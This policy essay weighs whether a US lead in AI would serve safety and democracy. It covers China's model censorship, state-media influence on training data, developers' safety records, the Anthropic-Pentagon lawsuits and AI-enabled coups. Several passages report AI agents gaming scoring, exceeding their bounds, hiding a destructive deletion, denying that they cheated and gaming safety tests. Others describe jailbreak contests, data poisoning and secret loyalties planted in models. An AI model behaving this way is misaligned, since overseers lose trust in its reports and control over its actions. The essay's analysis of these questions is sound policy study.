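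| Proposal | What China would have to do | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make its developers report, assess and test large training runs | Safer models at home |
| International AI Agency | Accept common standards, monitoring and eventually inspectors | The same checks on American developers, and a share of the benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Have its rules certified and its chips registered and audited | Advanced chips |
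| Allied partnership | Nothing at first | Possibly an agreement later |
| Draft treaty | End frontier training, restrict research and open small clusters to monitoring | The same limits on the United States |

The draft treaty would keep America's existing models ahead of China's, but America would also give up the most, because it has the most chips and the largest planned training runs. The treaty may therefore be less one-sided than it looks. America's larger sacrifice also makes it harder to win support for the treaty in Washington than in Beijing, and its drafters accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

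### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024) describes how a coalition of democracies could use a lead to win agreement. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits with other countries, and withholding chips from states that refuse the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the nuclear programme that Amodei also took as a model for his entente.

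O'Keefe's scheme differs from a lead sought only for advantage because an excluded country can do something to end its exclusion. Under the present American controls, a Chinese company gains nothing by testing its models more carefully. Under the scheme, China could get chips by adopting the rules, which the coalition's own companies would also have to follow. That would give Beijing a reason to regulate and some evidence that the rules were more than a pretext for holding China back.

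The United States is far from meeting the first commitment. It has no federal law requiring safety tests before a model's release, and its voluntary framework is secret. It could hardly ask China to accept rules that it doesn't apply to OpenAI.

The coalition would also have to decide which rules China must follow to get chips. China might accept tests for cyberattacks and loss of control, because those dangers threaten the Communist Party too. But Anthropic's main fear is that the Party will use AI for repression, which safety tests don't prevent. If the coalition asked only for safety, it would be supplying chips to a government that watches and silences its citizens. If it also demanded civil rights, China would almost certainly refuse, and the scheme would become ordinary containment. O'Keefe's plan is therefore more promising as a safety policy than as a way to protect freedom in China.

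### What the two governments did in 2026

China's proposals start from the opposite principle, that no group of countries should withhold AI from others. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a leading role for the United Nations, and it opposes exclusive blocs and technological barriers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China has an obvious interest in these principles because it is subject to export controls, though its plan to control its own AI exports fits them poorly. The principles do appeal to poorer countries, which Beijing is also courting with open-source models (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The emphasis on sovereignty would make it difficult for China to accept foreign inspectors.

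Direct talks between Washington and Beijing have had more modest goals. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks. When Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, both governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups. By mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI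 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent compute.

Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention this agreement and reports only that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the summit. Neither country can check whether the other keeps the military agreement, because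 inspectors who count chips can't see whether an officer or a program gave an order.

These contacts give Anthropic's claim only weak support. China was willing to talk, but the American lead was much shorter than the one Anthropic thinks would help. China, which was behind, asked for more coordination, and America resisted. Xi may be worried about AI, or he may want limits that would mostly bind America, and his public statements fit both explanations.

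Ding's warning has not had a real test either. The new chip controls didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting, but a hotline and a general promise require little trust. The controls would matter more if negotiators asked China to register its chips or let inspectors into a Huawei data centre. Washington has so far kept chips out of the AI talks, which means it has not tried to trade its strongest leverage for safety.

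## Whether AI takes on the values of the country that makes it

A democratic lead is worth having only if the fifth premise holds and democracies use AI better than authoritarian states would. Part of that premise is about the technology itself. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the best AI first appears will shape the rules for everyone else. If that is right, depending on Chinese models could be worse than depending on American ones, whoever the user is. A country might influence a model through its laws, the model's training text, the developers' choices or the care they take over safety.

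### Censorship by law

China has binding rules on what chatbots may say about politics. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before a company releases a service that could sway public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed this filing in 2024 and that the regulator audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

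The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the First Amendment would make one hard to defend in court. The closest measure is a July 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. There is also no federal statute that requires companies to test a model for safety before releasing it.

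Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the American models at most 2.8 percent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

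Several results suggest that the law is a cause. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more cautious in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much larger than the difference between one model's answers in Chinese and in English, so Chinese-language training data can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Measures, refused least. But its academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the law caused the difference. Seven of their nine models date from 2023.

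In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the request was set in China.

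The refusals also resembled ordinary Chinese censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses attempts to organise people. The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government.

American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Chinese law is unlikely to explain this. Perhaps their training made them less likely to help people organise where organisers risk arrest.

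The language of the question can matter as much as its subject. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. One reason may be that the Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so Moonshot has less to fear from its models' answers to foreigners.

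That doesn't necessarily conflict with the many English refusals that Liu and colleagues found. CAISI checked whether a model's answers repeated the Party's views, while Liu and colleagues checked whether a model would help with political activity. A model could answer an English question about Chinese history accurately and still decline to help with a petition in Shanghai. Counting only refusals can also understate censorship in Chinese, where 23 percent of the Chinese models' political answers dodged the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English.

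Chinese models don't refuse more often on every topic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured DeepSeek's overall refusal rate at 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, between GPT-5's 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1's 3.9 percent. DeepSeek refused most often on topics such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

### Propaganda in the training data

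A model can also absorb a government's views from its training text, and this affects American models too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a large open collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state media reached 24 percent.

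The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on such text to test its effect. When asked questions in Chinese, the new version gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time after training on as few as 6,400 documents. Commercial models showed a similar tendency. In a blind comparison, nine people judged the models' Chinese answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than their English ones in 75 percent of cases.

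In a comparison of 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the local languages of countries with less press freedom. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone proves little, but the Llama experiment shows how state media could produce it.

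A democracy could therefore own most of the world's chips and still train its models on an autocracy's propaganda. Some governments may already be trying to exploit this. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, which some analysts believe were meant to contaminate AI training data. American developers can filter out such text, but they first have to find it in every language their models learn.

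A model's origin still matters. When Messing compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

### What developers choose

Companies in the same country, under the same laws, still build quite different models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model rated how positive its own description was in a new conversation. This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which tends to give inconsistent results. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more positively. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively.

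Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was, possibly because Alibaba wants to compete abroad. These models date from late 2024, so the details have probably changed. But the results suggest that an American lead would spread the values of particular companies as much as those of the country.

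Buyl and colleagues regard some variety as healthy for a democracy and would rather prevent monopolies than require neutrality. They warn that politicians could abuse a neutrality rule because nobody can define neutrality objectively. Their warning is a reason to be wary of President Trump's order, even though it covers only what federal agencies buy.

Chinese companies also differ in how much they censor. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write social media posts supporting 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that it violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the uncontroversial requests but only 18 percent of the critical ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 complied with 99 and 92 percent, respectively. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 critical requests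 before they reached Kimi K3, so people who run that model on their own hardware would avoid at least that filter.

In their main test, Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A model's country of origin poorly predicted how often it complied. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 9 percent of the time and Google's Gemma 4 31B 78 percent, with all the Chinese models in between. Three models from the French company Mistral complied most often, at 88 to 91 percent. However, censorship explains part of the Chinese models' refusals, and Haiku also refused many harmless political posts.

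| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused political requests set in China (Liu and colleagues) | 86% on average | 23% on average |
| Refused the same requests set in a foreign democracy (Liu and colleagues) | 24% on average | 0% |
| Change in compliance from uncontroversial to China-critical claims (Quelle and colleagues) | 7 to 78 points lower | from 18 points lower to 14 points higher |
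| Helped to promote state media claims (Quelle and colleagues) | 25 to 76% | 9 to 78% |

The two countries' models are far apart on Chinese politics, but on foreign propaganda their ranges largely overlap.

### Safety practice

The best-known evidence that Chinese developers take less care over safety dates from 2025. It includes CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic adds that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

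The evidence is thinner for models newer than R1-0528, which came out in May 2025. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards have improved.

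In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that shows how much American models differ. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

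OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's models alone covered most of that range, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among those that cheated most often, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash and another American model, Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent), cheated more often than any of them.

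Gray Swan's November contest, in which people tried to break through models' safeguards, gave a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 models to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent.

Cheating on small tasks matters because it may lead to worse behaviour. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Even the best developers haven't solved the problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

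Comparisons between countries' models may also become less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

The Gray Swan results suggest that a model isn't safe just because it comes from a democracy. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some support for preferring American AI, but the two that cheated most were also American. No federal law required the good results or prevented the bad ones, and a longer American lead would help careless American companies as well as careful ones. A government could make AI a good deal safer by holding its worst developers to the standard of its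 best.

### Whether models spread a political system

Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead in AI would strengthen repression around the world. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, considers this fear an example of technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how societies develop. He quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who find the same mistake in America's early "Internet Freedom" agenda. Its supporters believed the internet would inevitably spread democracy, but it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. Yoo and Mueller therefore doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure would increase repression under governments that are not already authoritarian.

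Ding also thinks it unrealistic to divide AI into wholly American and wholly Chinese systems. Perplexity, the American company that offers a Kimi model, used to offer a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove its censorship. Such retraining may need little data. If 6,400 documents could make Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government, a similar number might make a small Chinese model less favourable. Users can also get round many refusals without retraining. Liu and colleagues report that an automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models to help with 74.5 percent of the English requests they had first refused.

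But most people use a model without modifying it. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction built into a model's weights is present in every copy, whereas earlier censors could only give orders to companies in their own country. A firm in Nairobi that builds a homework app on a Chinese open-weight model has little reason to retrain it on Chinese politics. If the app answers ten million questions a day and one in a thousand is about Chinese politics, the model's defaults affect ten thousand answers a day.

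The pupils who read those answers may not realise anything is missing. Pan and Xu note that a chatbot usually gives some reply, such as an apology or a false answer, which is harder to recognise as censorship than a blocked website. Censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

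The comparison with the internet is also limited because a network carries whatever people send over it, while a model writes the answers, which gives its developer more influence over what people read. The studies of Chinese models show this influence mainly in answers about China and its politics. They give no evidence that a country becomes more repressive when its people use Chinese chatbots. Ding can therefore be right that Chinese AI won't export a political system, even if it leaves many people knowing less about China.

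Retraining can fix this only if Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Anthropic observes that they seem to be moving away from publishing weights and keeping those of their best models private. Foreign customers would then have to use those models through the companies' services, with whatever filters they apply.

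## Whether democracies hold the users of AI to account

A police force can use a model to track protesters no matter which country trained it, so much of the fifth premise is about whether anyone can stop the people who use AI from misusing it. Supporters of a democratic lead expect courts, elections and a free press to do so. The US government put that expectation to a hard test in 2026, when it punished a company for refusing to lift its limits on military use of AI.

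### Why open criticism should help

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause an AI catastrophe because they suppress dissent, set targets from the centre and discourage officials from reporting bad news. They blame these practices for the Chernobyl accident and the destruction of the Aral Sea. They also quote Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who argues that such regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems".

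Chernobyl shows how secrecy can cause an accident. Soviet engineers had known for years that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power under some conditions, but the plant's operators didn't know how dangerous this was. After the explosion in April 1986, the government said nothing in public for almost three days, and spoke only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. In a more open country, an engineer might have made the flaw public or a regulator might have closed the reactors. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that finds its model deceiving testers and hides the result because the leadership has already announced a launch date.

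Democracies miss warnings too. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Nobody made sure that operators at similar plants learned from it, and 18 months later much the same fault led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A public inquiry then explained what had gone wrong, and the industry changed how it trained operators. Openness helped Americans learn from the accident but didn't prevent it. This would be a serious limitation if the first big AI accident were too large to recover from.

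The comparison only partly fits AI companies. They can keep their research secret, and competition gives them a reason to. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the evidence from METR's report on its research. But their employees can resign and speak to journalists, and California and New York protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

Classified programmes are harder to check. The US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, with approval from a court that met in secret. The public learned of it in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents. An appeals court ruled the programme illegal in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. The courts, press and legislature all acted once they knew, but they relied on someone willing to risk prison. Bengio's argument is therefore stronger for AI used by a hospital than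 for AI used by an intelligence agency.

### What studies of AI surveillance have found

The best evidence that AI helps authoritarian governments comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of nearly three million government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

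The researchers used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because people protest more on fine days and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Fine weather led to less unrest in places with more facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce about 50% more software, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other. However, the researchers counted unrest through news reports, so better censorship could look like fewer protests.

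In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, also from 2023, the same economists counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, and these purchases coincided with a decline in their political institutions. American exports didn't show this pattern. The study doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy more cameras. But unlike studies of chatbots, it gives some support to Anthropic's fear that Chinese technology strengthens repression abroad.

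Democracies also use AI surveillance widely. Steven Feldstein, a political scientist then writing for the Carnegie Endowment, searched public sources on 176 countries for *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). He found that at least 75 of them used AI for surveillance, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. The difference is probably partly because rich countries can afford more technology and a free press makes its use easier to discover. Feldstein's index doesn't separate lawful uses from abuses, so a camera that finds a stolen car in Lyon counts as much as one that follows Uyghurs in Xinjiang. According to Anthropic, Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition with biometric data and monitoring of communications.

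The difference between political systems is clearer after an abuse, because people in a democracy have ways to change the rules that a Uyghur misidentified by a camera in China does not. In 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his photograph. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on such a match alone. The European Union has gone further and banned most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

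All of these studies predate the use of powerful language models by police and armies. Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a march. A language model could also read the marchers' messages, work out who organised the march and write a report on each person.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for this work always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human approval. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department didn't at first consider these limits a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

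In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

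His second argument explains why a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy him. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. So far, a shortage of staff has limited what they can do with them. If an analyst takes an hour to put together a file on one person, files on 260 million adults would take

260 million hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 130,000 analysts for a year

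A model that did the same work for ten cents a file would cost $26 million. The times and prices are invented, but they show how a practice could become far more intrusive without any change in the law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide, rather than unelected executives. This is also an argument from democracy, and it resembles one of Anthropic's: *2028* says that responsibility for the rules on AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell a service doesn't take the decision away from the government, although it can make the decision hard to carry out if no rival will step in.

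Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though he gave some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred all companies that do business with the armed forces from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from supplying Anthropic with compute. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures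 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Associated Press).

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

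Lin also doubted that officials had feared sabotage. Their whole justification was a four-page memorandum. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech, and had denied the company a fair hearing before they acted.

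The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other law, from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's 2–1 ruling against Anthropic on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the person's motive doesn't matter. Anthropic can't change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon has to upgrade eventually. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage and concluding that it doesn't apply to a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

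| Question | California court, August | Washington appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a supplier a risk? | An adversary might sabotage or subvert the system | Anyone might manipulate the product, for any reason |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for criticism? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | A hearing afterwards was enough |
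| What was the effect? | Blocked the wider ban and the boycott by contractors | Kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems |

The Pentagon kept using Claude long after declaring it a threat. In September it planned to move all classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The armed forces used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, and have now stopped, according to a BBC report relayed by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

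On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

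### Which checks worked

Anthropic was able to criticise the government, sue it and win part of its case. The ban and the boycott could have cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and a judge stopped them within a month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This is hard to imagine in China. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the stock market listing of his company Ant within two weeks, and he largely disappeared from public life.

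But these checks did more to protect Anthropic than to protect the public from the uses of AI that the company objected to. The two courts ruled on procurement law, free speech and fair procedure, not on whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so the company's refusal mainly changed who would supply the AI.

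Anthropic's contract was a weak safeguard even while it lasted, because the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. According to Bot Mutiny, Pentagon officials also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Suppliers that want to keep their contracts may in future avoid asking how their models are used.

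In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that judges should review national security decisions, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify telling every military contractor to stop trading with Anthropic.

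The dispute also showed that Congress had not decided whether the armed forces could use AI in these two ways. A law on the question would have left Hegseth and Amodei with much less to argue about. Without one, an unelected executive tried to set limits on the government by contract, and the government responded by using a power that Congress had created to protect military supplies. The public could follow the dispute because they lived in an open society, but they had no say in the result.

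### What voters want and what they get

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Federal policy has mostly gone the other way. In September President Trump opposed a slowdown, and in December he signed a law to speed up power lines and permits. The country still has no statute that requires safety tests before a model's release.

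Polls about the pace of AI don't show which policies people want. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a pause, better protection for jobs or just fewer chatbots at their children's school. People also elect representatives for many reasons at once. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters got more of what they wanted where they could decide a question directly, as in the local referendums on data centres.

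Companies have an advantage between elections. A chipmaker that stands to lose billions will pay lobbyists all year, as Nvidia did against export controls, while most of the 64 percent will never write to their representative. But spending doesn't always work. According to Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did badly in November, and groups that favoured safety rules did well.

States such as California and New York have responded faster than Congress, but both the Trump administration and OpenAI want to limit state AI laws. A national standard could be better than 50 different ones. But if Congress takes this power from the states and then does little with it, the public will no longer be able to rely on the level of government that was most willing to act.

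Secrecy makes it even harder for voters to influence policy. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary testing scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test for cyberattacks could help attackers or let developers train for it. Hiding which models the scheme covers, how long officials may take or what happens to a company that refuses is much harder to justify. Without these details, voters can't tell whether the government is being too strict, too lenient or unfair to a company it dislikes. Unfair treatment is a real possibility, because in June the government forced offline the models of the company it had blacklisted in February.

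The new Congress may change this, because from January 2027 Democrats will lead the committees that can demand documents and question officials under oath. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. New legislation would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### How strong American checks are

V-Dem downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy in its ratings for 2025. This matters for the premise that democracies hold the users of AI to account, because elections alone are a weak check on how officials use it. Elections every two years are a slow way to stop a surveillance programme, and voters can't use them to stop one they don't know about.

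Some political scientists distrust such ratings because they rely on experts' opinions, which may reflect the mood of the time. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide. The midterm elections, in which the president's party lost both houses of Congress, were good news by that standard. V-Dem's score for 2025 covers neither the midterms nor the Anthropic dispute.

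The ratings still weaken the claim that a US lead in AI is automatically a lead for accountable government. A country can build most of the world's AI data centres in one decade and have quite different institutions in the next. Moving compute takes years, and weaker courts wouldn't force its owners to give it up.

### If leaders need fewer people

Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that autocrats have always depended on skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may turn on them. AI could do some of the work of both groups. Anthropic makes a similar point about the people who carry out surveillance and repression. Both sources use this as a reason to keep ahead of authoritarian governments, but elected leaders also depend on soldiers and officials.

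In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out, and that he had not carried out the order. Many soldiers held back, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously against martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Machines that obeyed him might have cleared the building before the vote.

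A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose that an illegal plan needs n people and that each has a chance r of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently,

chance that nobody does = (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 1 percent, a plan that needs 1,000 people has about one chance in 23,000 of getting past all of them. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to 82 percent. People influence one another, and a leader can pick the 20 most loyal, so the chance for a small group may be even higher.

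*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that would go undetected as the government used them in the armed forces, and that might pass to later models they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop the group.

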